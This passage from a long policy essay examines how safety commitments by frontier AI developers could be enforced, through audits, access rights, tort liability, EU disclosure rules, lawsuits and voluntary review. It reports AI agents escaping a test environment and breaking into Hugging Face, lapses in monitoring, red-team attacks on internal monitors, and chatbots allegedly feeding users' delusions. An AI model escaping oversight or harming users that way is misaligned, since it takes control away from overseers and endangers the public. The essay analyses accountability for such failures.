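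Shue's account supports mandatory inspection only if broken safety commitments are a standard threat. There is a reasonable case that they are, since companies gain from releasing models early and several signatories of the Seoul commitments appear never to have published the frameworks they promised. But Shue allowed that the protection need not be legal, and thought strong customs could work better than laws nobody enforces. Medicine has such customs. Frontier AI has had only a few years to develop them, and Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause on the grounds that less careful competitors would carry on, which suggests that competition would weaken them.

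Daryl Levinson, an American legal scholar, took the link between rights and remedies further in *Rights Essentialism and Remedial Equilibration* (1999). He argued that the consequences of violating a right largely determine what the right amounts to, and rejected the idea that courts first work out what a right means and then look for a remedy. Suppose a factory has to pay €100 each time it pollutes a neighbour's air, and faces no other penalty. The neighbour has a right to clean air on paper, but in practice the factory can pollute for €100. The legal scholar Aziz Huq draws a similar lesson about the American constitution: "Without a remedy, a right has no practical value." Willett and Gordon quote this passage and call it uncontroversial.

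Levinson's argument also raises a problem for people who want stronger enforcement. He observed that judges who object to the consequences of a remedy sometimes narrow the right to avoid ordering it. *Justiciability and Remedies* similarly describes the US Supreme Court as adjusting its rules on who may sue, what rights they have and what relief they can get with the overall result in mind.

AI developers have more freedom than judges to do this, because they write their own safety frameworks. The more effectively a state enforces a framework, the more a company gains by promising little in it. Gallagher criticises Anthropic for a thin compliance document, which fits this pattern, although one example from a critic is weak evidence. If other companies do the same, auditors could find excellent compliance with promises that protect hardly anyone. Legislators could prevent this by setting the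 content of the duties themselves.

### Evidence in the developer's hands

People challenging older and simpler algorithms have also found that the developer held the evidence. Chatham House, a British policy institute, recounts how teachers in Houston challenged EVAAS, a privately developed scoring system, in 2017. The school district wanted to use its scores to dismiss teachers rated ineffective. A federal court allowed the teachers' claim to go ahead because they had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct, and the district settled and abandoned the system. The teachers did not have to show that any particular score was wrong. But they were suing a public employer, which the US Constitution obliges to follow fair procedures. A private AI developer has no such constitutional duty to its customers or to bystanders.

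Chatham House concludes that people who complain about an AI system may need data on how its makers designed and tested it, and on how it behaved in their own case. *Dual erosion of equality and remedy in algorithmic decision systems* (Johari, 2026) describes how secrecy and harm can reinforce each other, because nobody can review a biased decision whose basis is hidden, so the bias continues. The Indian state of Telangana cancelled 1.86 million food security cards between 2014 and 2019 using a system that matched records across government databases. Johari cites research that false matches were concentrated among people with common names, inconsistent spellings or incomplete records, who were often the least able to correct them.

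A family in Telangana at least knew it had lost its card, but someone at risk from an inadequately tested model has no comparable sign that anything is wrong. This makes premise 3 more plausible for frontier developers than for the makers of scoring systems, though there are exceptions, such as xAI's published score for dishonesty.

The claim that developers will not reliably hand over evidence also needs qualifying, because they sometimes do, as Anthropic did with its flawed evaluations in 2024. But such disclosures don't show how much a company kept back, and a company has the strongest reason to keep quiet about its worst breaches.

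### Two legal systems that drew the conclusion

#### The duty to investigate deaths

Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the right to life but does not mention investigations. The European Court of Human Rights inferred a duty to investigate in *McCann v. United Kingdom* (1995), after British soldiers in Gibraltar shot dead three IRA members they mistakenly believed could detonate a bomb. The judges reasoned that a ban on unlawful killing by the state would be ineffective in practice if no procedure existed for reviewing such killings. The state must therefore investigate effectively when its agents kill someone by force. Britain had satisfied this duty with an inquest that lasted 19 days and heard 79 witnesses. The court nevertheless found, by ten votes to nine, that Britain had violated the right to life in how it controlled and organised the operation.

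In later cases, including *Jordan v. United Kingdom* (2001), the court spelled out what makes an investigation effective:

- The authorities must open it themselves, without waiting for the family to complain.
- The investigators must be independent of the people involved, in practice as well as on paper.
- They must be able to establish whether the killing was justified and who was responsible, which includes taking reasonable steps to secure testimony and forensic evidence.
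- They must act promptly.
- The public must be able to scrutinise the investigation or its results sufficiently, and the victim's family must be able to take part as far as their interests require.

An investigation can meet these tests without finding the culprit, because the court judges the effort rather than the outcome. A developer's inquiry into its own model would fail the independence test, however honestly its staff carried it out.

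*Öneryildiz v. Turkey* (2004) is closer to the situation of an AI developer. In April 1993 methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and buried nearby slum dwellings, killing 39 people. Experts had warned the authorities of the danger two years earlier. The Turkish courts convicted two mayors only of negligence in office and gave them suspended fines worth less than €10 each. The European Court held that Turkey had violated Article 2 both by failing to prevent the deaths and by failing to respond to them adequately.

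The court extended the state's duties to any activity, public or private, that could endanger life, and to dangerous industries in particular. A state must regulate the licensing, operation, security and supervision of such activities. It must also give weight to the public's right to information, and it must investigate when people die. The court required an investigation because the true circumstances of such deaths are often known mainly to officials, a reason close to premise 3.

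Supervision, public information and investigation correspond fairly well to audit, access and incident investigation, so *Öneryildiz* is the best legal precedent for the argument. But it would leave much of the problem with AI commitments unsolved. The Convention binds states, so a victim would have to argue that a government had failed to supervise a developer. It is also unsettled whether training a frontier model counts as a dangerous activity. The duty to investigate usually arises after a death or a close escape, so a company that secretly crossed its own risk threshold without hurting anyone would not trigger it. The court also gives states considerable freedom in how they prevent such dangers and has not prescribed a particular form of inspection.

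#### The Aarhus Convention

Environmental law grants procedural rights even when no one has died. The Aarhus Convention, a treaty that European governments and others adopted in Denmark in 1998, starts from a substantive right to live in an environment adequate to one's health and well-being. To help protect that right, governments must guarantee three procedural rights.

| | What members of the public can do | Main limit |
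|---|---|---|
| Information | Ask a public authority for environmental information without giving a reason, and normally get an answer within a month | Covers what authorities hold, or what others hold for them |
| Participation | Comment before an authority permits certain activities, such as refineries and large waste plants | The authority must take comments into account but need not follow them |
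| Justice | Challenge a refusal of information, an unlawful permit, or a breach of environmental law by an authority or a company | National law decides who may bring some of these challenges |

AI legislators could copy the treaty's approach to trade secrets. An authority may refuse a request in order to protect legitimate commercial confidentiality, but it must disclose information about emissions that is relevant to protecting the environment. Legislators could treat the results of dangerous-capability tests like information about emissions, except for details that would help an attacker.

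But the right to information works only if somebody has already collected it. A resident who suspects a private factory of poisoning a river cannot use the treaty to demand measurements that the factory has never given to any authority. She depends on other laws to make the factory report them or let inspectors in. An Aarhus Convention for AI might therefore give researchers the risk summaries that developers send to California's emergency services office, but it would not give them the underlying test logs, which stay with the company.

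### What a breach costs the company

Economists reach the same problem from the company's side. Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) is the classic source for weighing the gain from a breach against the expected penalty. Take again a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, which faces a fine of up to €600 million in the EU, and suppose that it could save €50 million by leaving out a safeguard. If the company cares only about money, the fine deters it when

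chance of sanction × €600 million > €50 million.

The chance of sanction must therefore exceed 50/600, or about 8.3%. That sounds easy to achieve, but a regulator has to complete every step of the enforcement chain. Suppose that it has a 0.5 chance of detecting the breach. If it does, it has a 0.5 chance of tying the breach to the right model, then a 0.4 chance of proving that the conduct fell short of the duty, and finally a 0.8 chance of imposing the fine. The chance of completing all four steps is

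0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.08, or 8%.

The expected fine is €48 million, so the company still gains an expected €2 million by leaving out the safeguard. If access to the company's records doubled the chance of proof to 80%, the chance of sanction would rise to 16% and the expected fine to €96 million. The company would then do better to keep the safeguard.

In *Right-Remedy Equilibration and the Asymmetric Entrenchment of Legal Entitlements*, Coenen describes a similar imbalance in lawsuits against governments. The person suing must satisfy every requirement for a remedy, while the government can defeat the claim by winning on one. An AI developer likewise needs only one step in the case against it to fail, and it may be able to choose which. It can keep poor records, describe a new model as an update, or write a vague commitment.

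The same invented figures also show that better proof is only one way to deter the company:

| What changes | Chance of sanction | Expected fine | Does the breach pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8% | €48 million | Yes, by €2 million |
| Proof rises from 0.4 to 0.8 | 16% | €96 million | No |
| Detection rises from 0.5 to 1 | 16% | €96 million | No |
| Sanction after proof rises from 0.8 to 0.9 | 9% | €54 million | No |
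| Every step is certain, but the fine is €1 million | 100% | €1 million | Yes, by €49 million |

In this example, a regulator slightly more willing to impose fines would be enough, because the company was so close to the threshold. If the gain had been €90 million, that would no longer work, but doubling the chance of either detection or proof still would. The arithmetic therefore gives no reason to favour proof over detection. Evidence about audits and inspections is needed to determine which is cheaper to improve.

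A fine of €1 million cannot deter a breach that gains a developer €50 million, even if the penalty were certain. California's maximum fine is about €1 million per violation, so the state would have to establish around fifty violations before the fines alone outweighed the gain. Giving its attorney general unlimited access to developers would not change this. Access could still help by exposing a breach to customers, investors or the press, because the damage to the company's reputation might cost it far more than the fine.

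The calculation also assumes that regulators never fine an innocent company. If they wrongly fined 2% of the companies that kept their safeguards, a company that kept its safeguard would still face an expected fine of €12 million. Leaving the safeguard out would then add only €36 million to the expected fine, rather than €48 million. Good investigations therefore deter breaches partly by clearing companies that behaved well, so honest developers have a reason to want them.

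### Which means of proof?

If all four premises are true, people need some way to get evidence that the developer would rather keep to itself, but it does not follow that this has to be an audit, an access right or an incident investigation. A landlord has to be able to prove that a tenant has not paid the rent, but he can do that with a bank statement and does not need a right to search the tenant's desk. In *Saving Human Rights from Human Rights Law*, Tasioulas criticises a similar leap in human rights law, where he thinks lawyers have been too quick to assume that rights belong in legislation and the courts.

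Johari lists independent audits as one of several reforms, alongside rules for disclosing evidence in court and rules that shift the burden of proof to the company. Whistleblowers can also bring out evidence. Another option is to rewrite the duty so that failing to check is itself a breach. Chatham House describes Ed Bridges's challenge to South Wales Police's use of facial recognition. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that the police had broken their equality duty by not taking all reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased. The court had no evidence that it was biased and did not need any to find a breach. It also held that the technology's commercial confidentiality did not reduce the duty. A developer with a comparable duty to test for a danger could breach it by having no adequate test to show.

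The three procedures also need separate arguments, because they reveal different things. If someone attacks a hospital, last year's audit will not reveal what the attacker got from a model. If a company crosses a risk threshold with a model it never releases, there may be no incident to investigate. Someone could accept the case for investigating serious accidents and still reject routine audits.

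The argument is strongest for breaches that nobody outside the company has noticed. Shifting the burden of proof helps a victim who has already sued, and a duty to keep test records helps a regulator who already has a reason to ask for them. Neither helps much when no one suspects a breach. Chatham House notes that systems based on individual complaints deal better with serious harm to a few people than with harm to many. A small increase in the risk of catastrophe affects everyone slightly and gives no individual a reason to complain. To deal with such breaches, an alternative to audits and access would first have to reveal them.

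## The case that courts and liability can supply the proof

Courts can order an AI developer to hand over its records, even at the request of a private individual. Some lawyers therefore think that safety duties can be enforced without standing audits or inspections. Under tort law, the law of civil wrongs, someone hurt by a company's carelessness can sue, get the evidence through the court and collect damages, and companies that expect such suits will take more care. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, defends an ambitious version of this view in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), a reply to three writers who saw liability as a stopgap until proper regulation arrived.

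Liability gives companies a reason to look for the best precautions themselves, because they pay for the harm they cause. They also know their own models better than any regulator, which would have to decide in advance which tests and safeguards to require. Injured people have a reason to investigate too. In the United States, their lawyers often finance the case in return for a share of the damages, so the state pays for little of the search for evidence beyond the court's time.

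### Getting evidence, or managing without it

The main tool is discovery, the stage before trial when each side can demand evidence from the other. In American federal courts, a claimant can request documents, question staff under oath, subpoena third parties and inspect the other side's premises if that is relevant and proportionate. The EU's AI Office has no right to enter premises when it investigates a model. But to reach discovery, a claimant needs enough facts to make the claim plausible, or the judge can dismiss the case before the company has produced any evidence.

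Discovery can force an AI company to hand over extensive records. In a copyright case brought by newspapers and authors, the claimants and OpenAI agreed on a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, but OpenAI then proposed to hand over only those that involved the claimants' works. *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026) reports that a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, with users' identities removed, and that a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. The judges thought that even conversations unrelated to the claimants' works could be relevant to OpenAI's defence. A claimant in a safety case could make a similar argument for seeing how a model had responded to other dangerous requests. However, the newspapers could afford a long dispute over evidence, and the logs are under a confidentiality order, so the public may not learn what is in them.

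Once a company can reasonably expect a lawsuit, it must preserve relevant evidence. If it destroys any, a court may tell the jury to assume that the evidence would have hurt the company's case. For electronic records, American federal courts allow that instruction only if the company meant to deprive the other side of the evidence. Careless deletion may bring milder measures. The duty also does not cover tests the company never ran or logs it never kept.

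Sometimes the accident itself is enough evidence of negligence. In *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from an English warehouse onto a man walking below. He could not say what the warehouse staff had done wrong, but the court held that barrels do not normally fall out of warehouses unless someone has been careless, and left the owner to explain the accident. Lawyers call this rule *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). It generally applies when that kind of accident rarely happens without negligence and the defendant controlled whatever caused it.

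The break-in at Hugging Face looks like a good candidate for the rule, since OpenAI controlled both the agents and the test environment they escaped from. But judges had long experience of barrels, and OpenAI could reply that nobody knows how often agents escape from careful developers. The rule fits even less well when a criminal uses a released model, because the developer no longer controls what happens.

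Under strict liability, a claimant does not have to prove that the defendant was careless. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the examples of someone who keeps a pet tiger and someone who blasts with dynamite. Both must pay for injuries they cause a neighbour or anyone else, even if they took reasonable precautions. American law applies this rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and can create large risks even when done carefully. Manufacturers face a different form of strict liability for defective products. The claimant must still prove that the product had a defect, which for a chatbot may be nearly as hard as proving carelessness.

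### Weil's proposal

Weil wants courts or legislators to treat developing frontier AI as abnormally dangerous. A claimant would then not have to prove that the developer skipped a test or broke its safety framework. In this respect his proposal bypasses safety commitments more than it enforces them, and much of the company's internal evidence would no longer affect whether it had to pay.

Ordinary compensation would still deter too little, because most of the expected harm lies in disasters so large that nobody could compensate the victims. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes charging developers for that risk earlier, through punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. If a smaller accident showed that a developer had risked a catastrophe, the developer would pay for that risk as well as for the accident.

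Suppose that a flaw in a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $10 trillion, and a 1 in 10 chance of causing a smaller accident that costs $100 million. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $1 billion. To make the company bear that cost through the smaller accident, a court would need to set punitive damages so that

0.1 × punitive damages = $1 billion.

The company would pay $10 billion in punitive damages and $100 million in compensation. If only half of such accidents led to a successful suit, the punitive damages would have to be $20 billion.

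American courts could not easily award such sums today. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and the ratio in this example is 100 to 1. In his summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil names the limits on punitive damages and the need to prove negligence as the two main failings of current law.

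Even under Weil's rules, a claimant would have to prove that she suffered harm, that an AI system caused it, and which company was responsible. To get punitive damages, she would also have to show that the most cost-effective ways of preventing accidents like hers would tend to reduce the much larger, uninsurable risk of catastrophe. A court would need an estimate of how likely that catastrophe is, and the best evidence for one is probably the company's own test results. Strict liability therefore spares the claimant from needing inside evidence to prove fault, but she would still need it to get punitive damages.

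Weil also admits that companies might work hard to eliminate "warning shots", the small accidents that lead to lawsuits, and do little to prevent a catastrophe. To discourage this, he ties punitive damages to precautions that reduce both risks. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) outlines his proposal for compulsory insurance, at levels that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. Insurers would presumably want to see a developer's tests before pricing the risk, so the scheme might bring audits back as a condition of cover.

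### The EU's presumptions

European legislators have kept the claimant's burden of proof but made it lighter. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) counts software as a product and applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Under Article 9, a claimant who has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate and take account of trade secrets, which it can protect with confidentiality measures. It can also require the company to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand.

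The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that many EU member states had very limited disclosure rules until now. The recitals to the EU's *Directive 2024/2853* say that a company may have to create new documents by compiling or classifying the evidence it holds. A claimant could therefore ask for a usable summary of a model's safety tests instead of a large volume of raw files.

Article 10 begins with the usual rule that the claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. It then lists facts that allow the court to presume one of these elements.

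| What the claimant establishes | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose evidence as Article 9 requires | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
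| Proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link, or both |

The company may rebut any of these presumptions. The last one matters most for AI, because the recitals give machine learning as an example of the complexity that can make proof too difficult. A claimant must argue that proof is excessively difficult but does not have to explain how the AI system works. The presumption about undisclosed evidence is stricter than the American rule on lost electronic records, since Article 10 does not mention intent. If the law required a product to keep logs and the product could not do so, the court presumes a defect.

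The second presumption requires the breach of a mandatory rule, so breaking a voluntary commitment alone does not trigger it. The commitment might still help the claimant, because a product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, and courts consider how the company presented the product.

Suppose again that an attacker uses a model to shut down a hospital's network and a patient dies as a result. Her family could sue the developer, and the attacker's part in the death would not reduce the developer's liability to them. If the family had plausible evidence, perhaps from the police, that the attacker used this model, the court could order the developer to produce the conversation logs. The hospital could not claim under the directive, which compensates only natural persons and excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes. Hugging Face, as a company,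 could not claim for the break-in either.

A developer also escapes liability if it proves that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service, or that scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The first defence would probably cover many models that stay in the laboratory. The second could help companies whose models behave in ways nobody predicted.

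#### What the withdrawn directive would have added

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law for fault-based claims, the AI Liability Directive. According to a draft recital in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, it would have set common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof for damage caused by AI systems. Its main addition was a way to get evidence before suing. If the provider of a high-risk AI system refused someone's request for evidence, that person could have asked a court to order its disclosure. If the provider disobeyed the order, the court would have presumed that the provider had breached its duty of care.

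Once a claimant had shown fault, the court could also have presumed, under certain conditions, that the fault led to the AI system's output. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused the damage. Businesses could also have brought claims, so the hospital might have benefited from this presumption. But the disclosure rule covered only high-risk systems, so it would not have applied to every general-purpose model.

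The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and withdrew it later that year. Europeans therefore have no EU-wide right to obtain evidence from an AI developer before they sue. Some national laws provide one, and the Product Liability Directive leaves those laws in place.

### Two cases, and where their evidence came from

#### Benavides v. Tesla

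In April 2019 a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, while the driver was reaching for his dropped phone. It hit a parked car, killed Naibel Benavides and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Shortly after the crash, the car sent Tesla a file of video and sensor data and deleted its own copy. Tesla said for years that it did not have the file.

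The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that the claimants had hired a hacker, who recovered data from the car's Autopilot computer and showed that the upload had taken place. Tesla then found the file on its own servers. It denied hiding anything and said it had made a mistake. The data helped the claimants' experts reconstruct what the car had detected before the crash. That month a federal jury in Miami gave Tesla a third of the blame and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

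The case is good evidence for the liability view, because private claimants obtained something that the company had said it did not have. To do so, they needed the wrecked car, which still existed, and an expert who could open its computer and contradict Tesla. A frontier model runs on the developer's servers, so after an attack nobody else may have an equivalent object to examine. The verdict also came more than six years after the crash, and an AI company might release dozens of models in that time.

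#### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, who was 16, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents found months of conversations with ChatGPT on his phone and sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. The conversations gave them most of their initial evidence, so they could begin without discovery. They compared successive versions of OpenAI's published behaviour guidelines to argue that the company had weakened its safeguards. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused the death, said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and gave the court fuller transcripts under seal.

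Discovery burdens families too. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had asked the Raines for a list of everyone who attended their son's memorial.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists *Raine* among a dozen cases that the San Francisco court agreed to handle together. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that the group has since grown to 33, all before Judge Ethan Schulman. As of 1 December, a central question was still whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI calls it a service, which would put it outside strict product liability. The families would then have to rely more on negligence, and therefore on evidence of what OpenAI knew and did. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) notes that the court in a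 similar case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, treated a chatbot as a product because the complaint concerned its design features.

Causation may be harder to prove than either question. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT fed his delusions, and both estates sued OpenAI. In April 2026 a federal judge let the son's estate continue its case alongside the mother's. According to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, the judge reasoned that whether ChatGPT caused her death was not necessarily the same question as whether it caused his.

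### Harms that are hard to bring to court

The Raines knew that their son had died, and they had his conversations. Many people harmed by an AI system will not know that it harmed them and will have no such records. The directive's three-year limit for suing starts only when the victim knows, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. But the right to compensation generally expires ten years after the product goes on the market, even if the victim has not found out by then.

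Other victims know they were harmed but cannot trace the harm to a model. If someone releases a pathogen after consulting several chatbots and destroys his computer, the victims will not know which developer to sue. American courts have occasionally helped in such cases. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women whose mothers had taken the drug DES could not identify the manufacturer, and California's Supreme Court let them recover from several manufacturers in proportion to market share. But those manufacturers had sold essentially the same drug, whereas AI models differ in their safeguards. The same rule would make a careful developer pay for harm caused by a careless competitor's model, which would weaken the incentive to be careful.

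A near miss leaves nobody to compensate. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court gave the example of a woman who drives home past a reckless driver and arrives safely, and said she has reason to celebrate but no grounds to sue. Goldberg and Hansen quote the passage with approval in *Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation*. The rule is awkward for AI safety, because a developer that releases a dangerous model and gets lucky has done the same thing as one whose release causes harm.

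Governments can sometimes sue where individuals cannot. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly for claiming without good grounds that its products were safe. Bernard and Hendrix report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) that Iowa brought a separate claim over the testing of autonomous agents. The complaints also cite OpenAI's own admissions about the Hugging Face break-in, without which the states would have had less to plead.

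Damage can also exceed what a company owns. If a developer worth $100 billion causes $1 trillion of damage, it can pay at most a tenth, so it has less reason to prevent the rest. Insurance helps only up to the limits insurers will accept. Anthropic told prospective investors in November that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). The fund is suing Anthropic, so its paraphrase is not neutral, but the point counts against both Weil's insurance scheme and ordinary damages.

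Finally, a company's terms of use may keep a claim out of court. OpenAI's terms have required American consumers to take most disputes to private arbitration, unless they opt out soon after signing up, and to give up class actions. Arbitrators usually allow less discovery than courts, and their hearings are not public. But a federal judge in California refused to let Microsoft force some claims by ChatGPT users into arbitration, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. In the EU, contracts cannot limit liability under the new directive.

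Bystanders usually have not agreed to any terms. In February 2026 a shooter killed six people at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, months after OpenAI had flagged and closed her ChatGPT account. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) describes 30 complaints in which people who were there allege that OpenAI's public-relations side overruled safety staff who wanted to alert the police. OpenAI denies this. Discovery could settle the dispute, because the answer is probably in internal messages. But the claimants must first keep their cases in California, and OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss seven earlier suits on the ground that British Columbia is the better place to hear them.

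### Class actions and trivial claims

Supporters of liability argue that class actions can address harms too small to justify individual lawsuits. In a class action, a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, so a million losses of $50 become a case worth $50 million. One model serves millions of customers, and if the same faulty safeguard affected all of them, a court could examine it once. Plaintiffs may also be able to use statistics to show that a group suffered harm when no individual members could prove their own.

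But a chatbot gives each user different answers. If the deaths of a mother and son in the same house raise separate questions of causation, a class of a million users will raise many more. A class action also does not solve the problem of near misses, at least in federal court, where *TransUnion* requires every class member who claims damages to have suffered a concrete injury.

Legislators could get around this by giving individuals a statutory right to sue over a breach, known as a private right of action. If the statute set a fixed payment for each violation, state courts could hear a case even when nobody had been harmed. California and New York chose not to include a private right of action in their frontier AI laws.

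Writing for the Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, Goldberg and Hansen argue that private rights to sue mostly reward lawyers for finding technical errors. Under the federal law on unwanted calls and texts, a consumer can recover up to $1,500 per message without showing any damage. Claimants filed 2,788 cases under it in 2024, 67% more than in 2023. One woman filed more than 600 disability suits over hotel websites without intending to stay at the hotels. Many defendants settle because fighting costs more.

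These examples are a good reason to be cautious about fixed payments, though the figures do not show how many of the cases lacked merit. They do not count against suits like *Raine*, and Goldberg and Hansen accept that injured people should be able to sue. But the injury requirement they favour also excludes near misses and risk thresholds crossed in secret. A statute that pays people for breaches that did not injure them would cover those cases, but would probably attract trivial ones too.

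One compromise is to let private parties sue for a court order but not for money. The Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other non-profit groups are trying something similar in California, where they sued five frontier developers in November under the state's unfair competition law. They want the court to restrain the companies and are not claiming damages, although the law still requires private claimants to show that they lost money or property of their own. Without damages to share, few commercial lawyers would bring either trivial or serious cases. The groups' complaint also relies heavily on incidents that the press or the companies had already made public.

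## The case for disclosure and voluntary review instead of compelled access

A lawsuit depends on evidence that somebody has already uncovered. Some companies, officials and scholars think enough evidence will emerge without a law that gives outsiders access to a developer's files. They think developers should publish their safety frameworks and test results and invite reviewers of their own choosing. They expect employees, customers and insurers to then notice broken promises and penalize the company for them.

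The most powerful supporter of this view is President Trump. He has encouraged "self-policing" and, AP reported in December, objects to anything that could hinder an industry he considers vital to global competition and the stock market. The White House accord, which is unenforceable, reflects that preference. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American think tank, argued in *Flexible, Pro-Innovation Governance Strategies for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that audits are useful as voluntary good practice, but warned that a legal mandate could become as slow as American environmental review.

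While the EU was drafting its code of practice, a group of model providers asked in the *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code* for outside assessment to be optional. Under their proposal, the code would encourage it only if a company lacked the expertise to assess a risk itself and could not show that its model added no substantial risk to those already on the European market. CCIA Europe, a trade association of large technology companies, complained in March 2025 about the burden of external risk assessments. Meta refused to sign the final code, which it said went well beyond the AI Act.

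At least one developer is open to mandatory assessments. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote that the company would prefer independent technical assessments "to be required at the federal level", according to CNBC (2026).

The best argument for voluntary review is that it has already given outsiders more access than American law requires. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another safety research organisation, read records of the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic let a METR employee spend three weeks attacking its internal monitoring systems, which uncovered several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*. No statute required either company to do this. A company can be open with reviewers it trusts. If it had to admit whomever a regulator sent, it might write less down and answer every question through lawyers. The obvious weakness of voluntary review is that a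 company can stop inviting reviewers.

### Public statements

A company that makes a specific public claim about safety can be sued if the claim is false. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI, partly on this basis. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. It also alleges that in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped the test environment.

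California is suing OpenAI under its general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, so it did not need a statute on AI audits. It is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The total depends on how a court counts violations. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading material about pelvic mesh implants, based on more than 240,000 violations of the unfair competition law and a related advertising law at $1,250 each. A false public statement could therefore cost a developer far more than the $1 million maximum for a violation of SB 53.

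OpenAI told the Associated Press that California's lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). It also said it had published detailed reports and engaged constructively with the attorney general. No court has ruled on the allegations.

If the allegations are true, they show that a false statement can go unchallenged for a long time. OpenAI learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. If Hugging Face hadn't noticed, OpenAI's public assurances might still look accurate. The company later told the attorney general's office, which has subpoena power, that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. But California says that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information,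 blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Evidently, a power to compel evidence can produce very little until a court enforces it.

OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning to sell shares to the public. Once they do, investors could sue over false safety claims that inflated the share price. That would give both companies another reason to make accurate claims, though they could also lower the risk of being sued by making vaguer ones.

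### Customers and insurers

A bank that wants to use an AI model in its call centres can refuse to sign the contract until the developer produces an independent report. The contract can also require the developer to report incidents, and the bank can sue if the developer hides one. American companies already ask cloud software suppliers for a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines the supplier's controls over matters such as security and confidentiality. No general law requires these reports, but a supplier without one may struggle to win large customers.

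Insurers have long inspected dangerous technology. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in Connecticut in 1866, insured factory boilers and sent its own engineers to examine them. Factory owners accepted the inspections because they wanted the insurance. An AI insurer could likewise ask for test results, charge careless developers more and refuse to insure the worst.

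But boilers exploded often enough for insurers to price the risk. Nobody has comparable figures for AI catastrophes, which may also cost more than insurers can cover. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities from some policies. An insurer that excludes a risk has no reason to inspect it. Even for boilers, private inspection did not satisfy legislators. Massachusetts imposed compulsory rules in 1907, two years after an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton killed 58 people.

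Customers also mainly protect their own interests. The bank wants to know whether the model is accurate and whether its clients' data are safe. It gains little from learning whether the same model could help a stranger make a pathogen, because most of the victims would be outside the contract. Neither the bank nor its insurer has much leverage over a model that the developer uses only internally. Pressure from customers and insurers should therefore work fairly well for security and reliability but poorly for the dangers that safety frameworks mostly address.

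### Employees

Employees can notice safety problems that customers and insurers cannot see. Twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI in October that two of its employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing, and that executives had replied that the tests had to move fast to ship the models on time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, notes that the letter relies on The New York Times for this account. If the report is right, people inside OpenAI had identified the problem well before any outsider could have, but outsiders did not learn of the warning until after the attack.

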